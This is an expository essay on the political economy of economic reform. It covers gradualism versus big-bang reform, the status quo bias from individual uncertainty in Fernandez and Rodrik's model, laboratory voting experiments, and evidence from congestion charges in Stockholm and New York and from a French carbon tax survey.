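Reformers who cannot pay or insure the losers may still win votes by changing the pace of reform. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modeled the transition from socialism in Eastern Europe, where people were unsure whether the reforms would work and how they would fare. They showed that a gradual package can be easier to start than one that introduces every reform at once.

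The advantage comes from being able to stop early. Suppose that a reform has two parts and is equally likely to succeed or fail for everyone alike. Success is worth $300 to each voter. If voters adopt both parts at once and the reform fails, each will have lost $350 by the time they have undone it. The expected value is −$25, so they refuse. If they begin with one part, each bears $40 of disruption, and they find out whether the whole reform will work. Turning back at that point costs each of them another $100. The expected value is now

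−40 + 1/2 × 300 − 1/2 × 100 = $60,

and they vote to begin.

This argument depends on aggregate uncertainty. If everyone already knew that the reform would succeed, starting with one part would only add $40 to its cost. A trial would also fail to persuade the uncertain voters in the first 1991 example, who face the loser trap from Strulovici's model. Once the trial had shown who the 60 winners were, they would vote to complete the reform. Only the majority can choose to turn back, and an uncertain voter will probably not be part of it, so she would still expect to lose $100.

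Dewatripont and Roland also recommended ordering reforms so that the early parts create supporters for the later ones. This works if the people who gain early need the later parts to keep or increase their gains. It can fail, as in the two-stage example, because those who have not yet gained may stop the reform to avoid being outvoted.

### Opening one industry at a time

Gradual reform can also succeed even if voters learn nothing from it. Wei (1997), in *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, showed that a majority may block a beneficial reform introduced all at once but accept it in steps, because the steps can split the opposition.

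In a hypothetical economy, three protected industries employ 30 workers each, and 10 people work elsewhere. Opening any one industry to imports saves each person outside it $100. Half of the workers in that industry will find new jobs and lose $100 each, while the other half will lose $340 each. No worker knows which half she will be in, so each expects to lose $220 when her own industry opens.

If the government proposes to open all three industries in a single vote, each of the 90 workers expects to lose $220 and save $200. They vote no, and the proposal fails by 90 to 10, even though 55 people would have gained from it and total income would have risen by $1,200. If the government holds a separate vote on each industry, only the 30 workers in that industry oppose it. All three votes pass by 70 to 30, so the town opens all three industries.

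This can happen even if the workers are not short-sighted. Protecting another industry costs each of them $100 and does nothing to protect their own. They could stop the process only by agreeing beforehand to vote to protect one another's industries, and each group would be tempted to break the agreement when another industry came up for a vote. The result is harder to justify if the gains are smaller. If the 10 outsiders saved nothing, the package would reduce total income, but each separate vote would still pass by 60 to 30, with the outsiders abstaining.

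Wei found that when voters would accept reform either all at once or in steps, doing it all at once often has more support and is more efficient. If each worker expected to lose only $190 when her own industry opened, the full package would pass immediately, and holding three votes would only delay the benefits.

### When small steps are too small

Fernandez and Rodrik's suggestion that a reform may need to be large applies to gradualism that makes every change smaller, not to gradualism that divides a reform by industry. If the tariff cut in the example of the $40 course were halved, workers who moved would gain $75 instead of $150, and those who stayed would lose $15 instead of $30. A one-in-three chance of a $90 improvement is worth $30, less than the price of the course, so nobody would take it. All 90 workers would lose $15, and the reform would create no new exporters to support the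 next step.

These three arguments are compatible because they address different obstacles.

| Approach | What voters are unsure about | Why it can win votes |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with one part and stop if it fails (Dewatripont and Roland) | Whether the reform will work | Failure costs less |
| Open one industry at a time (Wei) | Their own prospects, in the example above | Only a minority opposes each step |
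| Make a larger change (Fernandez and Rodrik) | Their own cost of adapting | Adapting becomes worth its cost |

Roland observed in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that supporters of rapid reform emphasize moments when opposition is unusually weak, such as the aftermath of a change of regime. A government then has less need to win over uncertain voters and more reason to worry about what its successor will do. Supporters of gradual reform focus first on getting the initial step approved, but both groups hope to end with a reform that nobody will reverse.

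### How easy a reform should be to reverse

The right to repeal a reform reassures voters who expect to be in the majority if it goes badly. It also lets losers enforce compensation, because as long as they have enough votes for repeal, winners must keep paying them or risk losing the reform. If repeal becomes too expensive, losers can no longer credibly threaten it, so uncertain voters will want their compensation before the reform begins.

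But the same right makes adapting riskier. Suppose a factory owner can spend $1,000 on retooling for export and earn an extra $400 a year for five years if the reform lasts. If voters repeal it after one year, the owner earns the extra $400 only once. Ignoring interest, retooling is worthwhile only if the chance of repeal is below 62.5%. Owners who think repeal is more likely than that will not retool. Like the workers who stayed put in the trade model, they will have no new stake in the reform to defend at the next vote.

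Dewatripont and Roland nevertheless found that gradual reform may increase investment, because investors gain less by waiting to see what happens. In the 1993 version of the paper, they added that strong investment may in turn make the reform harder to reverse. This can be consistent with the factory owner's caution. If voters can turn back after the first part, a bad reform is more likely to end early, but a reform that has survived that test may be safer to invest in than one that voters adopted all at once and have yet to judge.

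Governments sometimes try to make a reform last by making it expensive to repeal. Galiani, Torre and Torrens warn that this is risky, because voters or a later government may reverse the reform anyway, at a cost greater than its benefits. They suggest that international organizations also consider supporting reforms that come under attack. This could help a government through a temporary setback without making a bad reform more expensive to undo.

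## Evidence from the laboratory and from adopted reforms

Many theories predict that people will oppose a reform beforehand and accept it later. The Fernandez–Rodrik argument also predicts which people will do so. Many of the opponents should be people who do not know whether they will gain and have poor odds of gaining, and those who find out that they have gained should be the ones who change their minds. In the town with 30 known winners, the 70 uncertain residents oppose the road. If someone builds it anyway, 30 of those 70 should come to support it, and the other 40 should still want it closed.

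People may also come to accept a reform because they see that it works, because they get used to it, or because a government they distrusted keeps its promises. Each explanation predicts that a different group of people will change their minds.

| Reason for the change | Who should change their mind |
|---|---|
| They learn their own type | Uncertain people who turn out to gain |
| They learn the total benefit | Anyone who had doubted that the reform would work, including people who already knew their type |
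| They get used to the reform | Losers as well as winners |
| The government keeps its promises | People who had distrusted it, especially if their gain depended on a promised payment |

Uncertain people may also oppose a reform because they prefer what they know when they can't judge the odds, so their opposition alone doesn't confirm the Fernandez–Rodrik argument. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found that individuals were biased toward the status quo when the odds were unclear for only one of two options, as they might be for a new reform compared with a familiar arrangement. They found no such bias when the odds were clear for both options or unclear for both. Fernandez and Rodrik's uncertain voters, by contrast, support a reform when their odds are good enough, so a test of the argument has to vary the odds as well as the uncertainty.

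### Voting on reform in the laboratory

Experimenters can tell participants the total benefit of a reform in advance, so that participants are unsure only whether they themselves will gain or lose. Cason and Mui tested the 1991 argument this way in *Testing Political Economy Models of Reform in the Laboratory* (2003) and again in *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games* (2005). In the second experiment, people had to pay to take part in the decision, which gave them a reason to leave it to others on their side. For example, a resident who would gain $500 from the road should pay $20 to vote only if her vote has at least a 4% chance of deciding the result.

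This free-riding could have hidden the effect of uncertainty, but Cason and Mui found that uncertainty still made reform less common. They also found that a higher cost of voting reduced turnout in both the majority and the minority. This is hard to explain if everyone calculates perfectly, because when voting costs more, people who are indifferent between voting and staying at home must have a higher chance of deciding the result, and that may require one side to turn out in greater numbers. The results fit a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes would cost them more.

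*Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub, 2014) tested whether concern for others changes the vote. The researchers recruited 320 people at the University of Bremen and divided them into 64 groups of five. Everyone began with 240 points, worth €9.60, and every reform would raise the group's total by 20%. Each group voted twice by majority rule. If a group passed the reform in the first vote, its members learned whether they would gain or lose and could repeal it in the second. Only the result of the second vote affected their pay.

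The experiment had four conditions based on the two 1991 examples, with 16 groups in each. In the first pair of conditions, three people would gain 126 points each and two would lose 69 each. In the second pair, two would gain 224 each and three would lose 69 each.

| Who gains | What people know | Groups that passed the reform in the first vote | Groups with the reform in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
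| Three of five | Two know they will gain, three are uncertain | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Three of five | Everyone knows their type | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Two of five | One knows they will gain, four are uncertain | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Two of five | Everyone knows their type | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The most important result is in the first row. The three uncertain people should have blocked the reform, because each had a one-in-three chance of gaining 126 and a two-in-three chance of losing 69, yet ten groups passed it. Paetzel and colleagues reported finding no status quo bias in the groups' decisions.

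A bias is still possible, though. At the end, the reform was in force in half of the groups with uncertainty and three quarters of those without it, as Fernandez and Rodrik's argument would predict. But with only 16 groups in each condition, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The design also made the reform easy to pass. Known winners almost always voted for it, so a group with two known winners needed only one more yes vote. A third of the uncertain voters in these groups voted yes, and at that rate we would expect about 65% of these groups to pass the reform.

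Those yes votes also cost little, since an uncertain person expected to lose only 4 points, or 16 cents, while the group as a whole would gain €9.60. The polarization ratio was 69/126, or about 0.55, barely above the lower limit of 0.5 from the first 1991 example. If losers in the experiment had lost 126 points instead of 69, the ratio would have been 1, as in 1991, and an uncertain person would have expected to lose 42 points, or €1.68, but the reform would still have been efficient. Repeating the experiment with these stakes would be a much stronger test.

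### Voting for the good of the group

Before the vote, Paetzel and colleagues measured how much participants cared about others. Each participant repeatedly chose between an equal split of 100 points with a stranger and an unequal one. Some of the unequal splits had a larger total but gave the chooser less than the stranger, and sometimes less than the equal split. People who accepted such splits more readily were also more likely to vote for a reform when they did not know whether they would gain or knew they would lose. Among participants who knew they would gain, those who most disliked being ahead of others were more likely to vote against the reform.

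Attitudes to risk made no measurable difference. On average the participants were close to risk neutral, as Fernandez and Rodrik had assumed.

There were limits to how much people would give up for the group. Of those who did not know whether they would gain, 42% voted yes the first time, compared with 9% of those who knew they would lose. The known losers each had to give up 69 points, or €2.76, for the same gain to the group. People who thought their vote would decide the result were also less likely to vote for a reform that was bad for them.

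Paetzel and colleagues estimated that in a large electorate, 1,000 winners could pass a reform against the interests of up to 1,820 losers. But this estimate combines the yes votes of uncertain people and known losers. If we base it only on the votes of known losers, 1,000 winners could not outvote even 1,000 losers. Concern for others may help an efficient reform pass when uncertain voters expect to lose a few cents, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this when people know they will lose a substantial amount.

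Uncertain people voted yes more often when the odds were better. When they expected to lose 4 points on average, 33% voted yes, and when they expected to gain 4, 48% did. The difference could be due to chance, but the change in odds was worth only about 33 cents.

In the clearest result, eight groups passed the reform that would benefit only two of their five members, and seven of them repealed it once everyone knew who had lost. The participants already knew the total benefit, had no time to get used to the reform, and had no government to distrust, so learning whether they themselves had gained or lost was enough to change the result.

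However, the groups in this condition did not behave as forward-looking voters should. Because only the second vote affected their pay, they had no reason to pass the reform the first time and then repeal it. They could have rejected it first and passed it in the second vote, when nobody could undo it, and each uncertain person would have expected to gain 4 points. Fernandez and Rodrik excluded this case by assuming periods of equal length. Only one of the eight groups that rejected the reform in the first vote passed it in the second.

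The other experiments described earlier tested later models rather than the 1991 argument. They studied learning while voting, informed partners, and voting on whether to learn.

### The trade reforms that inspired the theory

Fernandez and Rodrik listed Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s as places where businesses opposed trade reform and then defended it. They then referred to "all three cases" and did not mention Taiwan again. Their 1990 working paper also took its examples from South Korea, Chile and Turkey.

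These histories led to the theory, so they are not an independent test of it. The 1991 paper contains no survey of business opinion before or after the reforms, and we do not know whether the owners who came to support an open economy were the same ones who had been unsure of their prospects.

The owners who supported the reform afterwards may not be the ones who had opposed it. Suppose 100 protected firms all oppose a tariff cut. After the cut, 60 of them close and 60 new exporters, which support it, open. Business opinion has gone from unanimous opposition to 60% support, although no owner has changed sides. To rule this out, we would need to follow individual firms, including those that failed.

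A further problem is that authoritarian governments imposed these reforms. Business owners who depended on the government for credit or licenses had reason to praise its policies in public, whatever they thought in private. Owners who believed the reforms were permanent also had less reason to keep fighting them.

The owners may also have learned that opening the economy was better for the whole country than they had expected. Or they may have invested in exporting and then defended that investment, as in Ciccone's version of the trade model. To distinguish the investment explanation from the 1991 one, we would need to know whether the owners were better off than before the reform or only better off than they would be if it were repealed.

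Fernandez and Rodrik also chose the leading cases of liberalization, all of which lasted. Their theory predicts that voters will repeal some reforms once people know who has lost, so a proper test must include repealed reforms too.

Uncertainty may not be necessary to explain the early opposition either. *The Rush to Free Trade in the Developing World* (1992), a later paper by Rodrik, estimates that trade liberalization typically redistributes about five dollars for every dollar it adds to total income. A government could expect fierce opposition to that much redistribution even if everyone knew who would win and who would lose.

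### A model of congestion charges

Congestion charges provide better evidence, because pollsters asked the public about them before and after adoption. Drivers pay to use busy roads, which reduces traffic, and the city can return the money to residents or spend it on public transport. De Borger and Proost (2012), in *A political economy model of road pricing*, applied Fernandez and Rodrik's 1991 argument to these charges. In their model, drivers do not know how hard they would find it to give up driving.

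An example from the 2010 version has 100 residents, of whom 53 drive. If we treat the amounts as euros, the city charges drivers €2 a trip, and 13 of them stop driving. The other 40 each save time worth €0.67. The city shares the revenue equally among all residents, so each receives €0.80.

| Group | Number of residents | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving | 40 | Lose €0.53 |
| Stop driving and lose | 5 | Lose up to €0.53 |
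| Stop driving and gain | 8 | Gain up to €0.80 |
| Never drove | 47 | Gain €0.80 |

If everyone knew whether they would gain, the charge would pass by 55 votes to 45. But the 53 drivers do not know, and on average they expect to lose about €0.37, so they all vote no and the charge fails. The 47 people who never drove know they will gain, but they are just short of a majority, which is the situation where the 1991 argument has the most force.

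De Borger and Proost also showed that the loser trap would lead the drivers to reject a temporary trial. They can foresee that the trial would reveal eight winners among them, who would then vote with the non-drivers to make the charge permanent. A city that wants a trial may therefore have to begin it without asking the voters.

The model predicts that the only people who switch to supporting the charge will be those who have stopped driving. People who keep driving always lose, because the time they save and their share of the revenue are worth less than the charge. If regular drivers also came to support a charge, we would need another explanation, or a version of the model in which some drivers value their time more than others.

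The model probably exaggerates how uncertain drivers are. A driver who carries heavy tools to work knows that she will keep driving, and one who lives beside a railway station can guess that she might stop. De Borger and Proost acknowledged that drivers may know roughly how much they need their cars. In that case, those most likely to stop driving would expect to lose less, and the result would hold for fewer charges.

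How the city uses the revenue from the charge also affects the vote. De Borger and Proost added residents who do not travel at busy times and compared equal payments to everyone with subsidies for public transport. Subsidies reduced drivers' expected losses and the number of people who would oppose the charge if they knew their types. This widened the range of charges that would fail beforehand but have majority support afterwards.

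### Stockholm and other European cities

De Borger and Proost collected figures from cities that had adopted charges, and found the same change of opinion in several of them.

| City | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 40% very negative | 17% very negative in 1998 |
| London | 40% for, 40% against in late 2002 | 50–60% for, 25–30% against |
| Stockholm | Polls showed a majority against | 51% for, 45% against in a city referendum |

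Stockholm ran a trial of a congestion charge from January to July 2006. The opposition had demanded a referendum first, but the governing parties did not hold one, because polls suggested they would lose. Voters in the city approved the charge after the trial, and it became permanent in 2007.

Some neighboring municipalities held their own referendums, in which 60% voted against the charge. The charge would not have had a majority if the authorities had counted all the votes together. This fits the theory if more people in these municipalities had to keep driving and learned from the trial that the charge made them worse off. It also means that the reversal in Stockholm depended partly on whose votes counted.

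According to Streetsblog, Stockholm's transportation director, Jonas Eliasson, said that the drawbacks of a congestion charge stand out more as its introduction approaches, so support falls into a "valley of political death". He said support recovers when people see the benefits and discover that "it's not so hard adapting to this".

The discovery that adapting is easy closely resembles what drivers learn in De Borger and Proost's model. But the first part of Eliasson's explanation, that people see the benefits, is about the reform's total benefits. The fall in support before adoption is also hard to explain with Fernandez and Rodrik's 1991 argument, unless people learn during that time who will gain and this lowers everyone else's odds of gaining.

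As part of the trial, the city also expanded public transport in August 2005, five months before the charge began. Someone who liked the new buses might have voted for the whole package without learning how much she would lose by giving up her car.

People may also have adjusted their opinions to a policy they could not avoid. De Borger and Proost mention Schade and Baum, who argued that people find it uncomfortable to live under a charge they dislike and so come to think better of it. Schade and Baum found some support for this in an experiment with hypothetical choices. In Stockholm, though, the trial had an end date and people knew they would be able to vote, which should have weakened the effect.

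The cities in the table also had politicians willing to act against current opinion. Voters in Edinburgh and Manchester rejected road charges in referendums. The theory is mainly about cities like these, where a charge is never introduced. We can't observe whether their voters would have changed their minds.

### New York

New York began charging drivers to enter central Manhattan in January 2025. Siena College, which regularly polls voters in the state, asked about the charge both before and after it started.

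| Siena poll | Choice offered | State: for–against | New York City: for–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Start the charge now or stop it for good | 22–59 | 29–62 |
| December 2024 | Support or oppose the $9 charge | 29–51 | 32–56 |
| March 2025 | Keep or eliminate the charge | 33–40 | 42–35 |
| May 2025 | Keep or eliminate the charge | 39–41 | No figure |
| June 2025 | Keep or eliminate the charge | 37–44 | More for keeping it |

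The August figures come from Streetsblog NYC (2024). NY1 (2025) reported the statewide result for December, and Newsmax (2025) reported the city result for December and the statewide result for March. Within about two months of the launch, city voters went from opposing the charge by 24 points to supporting it by 7, which Streetsblog NYC (2025) called "a dramatic turnaround". In June, more voters statewide still wanted to eliminate the charge than to keep it (Siena College, 2025).

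The change in city voters' opinion looks like what Fernandez and Rodrik would predict, but several other things changed too, including the question Siena asked after the launch. Between December and March, opposition among city voters fell by 21 points while support rose by only 10, and 16% placed themselves in the middle. Some former opponents may have stopped objecting without deciding that they had gained.

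Opinion had also begun to move before drivers had any experience of the charge. The gap in the city fell from 33 points in August to 24 in December. Between those months, Governor Kathy Hochul reduced the planned charge from $15 to $9. A lower price gives people a reason to change their minds even if they have always known their types.

Party loyalty is another explanation. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how Hochul became the congestion charge's most visible champion after President Trump attacked it. In June 2025, Democrats wanted to keep the charge by 51% to 30%, while three quarters of Republicans wanted to end it. A Democrat who never drives into Manhattan might have come to support the charge because Trump opposed it.

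In a Morning Consult poll described in PoliticsNY's *Congestion pricing* (2025), voters said they had noticed less traffic and faster commutes in the first four weeks. A voter can learn something about whether she gains personally from her faster commute, and can see from the lighter traffic that the policy works. Most people who noticed one probably noticed the other, so we can't tell which changed their opinion.

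The total benefit is still not entirely clear. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports the charge, cites an 11% rise in speeds inside the zone. *Twenty months of the toll* (SparkyData 2026) found that the answer depends on the measure. Speeds went up in the state's comparison of traffic before and after the launch but went down in the city's measure, which is based on yellow taxis. Researchers who used Google Maps data estimated that traffic moves faster than it would have without the charge. Voters may believe that the charge works, but they have not had a single agreed figure to settle the question.

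The regional differences are at least consistent with self-interest. In March 2025, voters in the suburbs near the city, many of whom depend on cars more than city residents do, favored eliminating the charge by 48% to 30%. But Siena's published figures do not separate people who drive into the zone from those who don't. Each poll also questions different people, so the polls show how overall opinion changed but not which people changed their minds.

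### The French carbon tax

In late 2018 the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement that began over fuel taxes, led the government to abandon a planned increase in its carbon tax. A few months later, Douenne and Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people on a new tax that would return its revenue in equal payments to all adults (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). The tax would have added about 11 cents to a liter of gasoline, and each adult would have received €110 a year.

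Douenne and Fabre surveyed French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be divided equally among adults. They estimated from household data that about 70% of people would gain money, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain, while 64% expected to lose. About 70% rejected the policy and 10% accepted it.

Accurate reasoning about the odds could produce some of the pessimism in these beliefs, even though they look plainly mistaken. If the payments return exactly what people pay in tax, the gains and losses in money add up to zero. Suppose that each winner gains the same amount and each loser loses the same amount. With 70 winners for every 30 losers, a loser must lose about 2.3 times as much as a winner gains. If 14% of people already know that they will gain, each of the others has about a 65% chance of gaining but should expect a small loss on average.

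This cannot explain how people responded to information about their own households. Douenne and Fabre used details of each household, such as its heating and how much it drove, to estimate whether it would gain. Depending on the estimate, they then told the respondent either that five in six households like theirs would gain or that five in six would lose. At those odds, a respondent told the former should expect to come out ahead. But among those who had expected to lose and were told they would probably gain, only about one in eight accepted it. Most of those who had expected to gain and were told they would probably lose did accept it.

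Voters in the 1991 model would use good and bad news equally well, and distrust could explain why the French respondents did not. People who doubt that the government will send the payments will expect to lose even if the researchers calculate that they will gain, because the calculation assumes that the payments arrive. People who dislike the tax for other reasons may also look for reasons to dismiss evidence in its favor. Douenne and Fabre considered both explanations, and also whether respondents were reasonably unsure that the estimate applied to them.

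Expectations about money did affect support for the tax. Douenne and Fabre compared people whose estimated gains were just above zero with people whose estimated losses were just as small. The groups were almost alike but received opposite messages. Douenne and Fabre estimated that convincing someone that she would not lose raised her chance of accepting the tax by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. This supports Fernandez and Rodrik's assumption that people vote based on what they expect for themselves. Beliefs about the tax's overall benefits mattered too. Many respondents thought it would do little for the environment, and those who believed it would work were more willing to accept it.

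The government never introduced this version of the tax, so nobody learned from experience whether they gained. The survey shows how people form expectations before a reform, but not whether the winners would have come to support it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To test the prediction about who changes sides, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after a reform. Before a congestion charge begins, they could ask each driver how she expects it to affect her budget and travel time, how sure she is, and whether she thinks it will reduce traffic. A year later, they could estimate from her toll payments and travel records whether she had gained, and ask for her opinion again.

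The most informative people to study would be those who were sure they would lose from the charge and did lose. They learned nothing new about their type, so if they came to support the charge, they must have had another reason. If even those among them who had expected the charge to reduce traffic changed their minds, it would be more likely that they had got used to it. If only those who had doubted it would work changed their minds, it would be more likely that they had learned its total benefit.

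Among drivers who had been unsure whether they would gain, Fernandez and Rodrik would expect support to rise much more among those who gained than among those who lost. The comparison should match drivers who had similar odds of gaining beforehand. Otherwise, the difference might arise only because people with better prospects are more willing to be persuaded.

An experiment could separate what drivers learn about themselves from what they learn about a reform's total effect. Researchers could give a few hundred drivers a sum of money and deduct a charge from it each time they drove at a busy hour. A group this small would not noticeably change traffic, so the drivers would learn how easily they could drive less but not whether a charge reduces congestion. If their support for a citywide charge rose compared with that of similar drivers who had not taken part, and rose mainly among those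 who had found it easy to adapt, the result would strongly support De Borger and Proost's explanation. The experiment would not show drivers how much time they might save, which is also part of their type.

A government could test whether distrust contributes to opposition to a carbon tax by sending the first payment to a random selection of households several months before the tax began, and sending the others only a letter promising the same amount. Both groups would have the same information about the tax and the same odds of gaining. If the households that had been paid were much more likely to support the tax, even after allowing for gratitude, doubts about the government's promise would explain part of the opposition.
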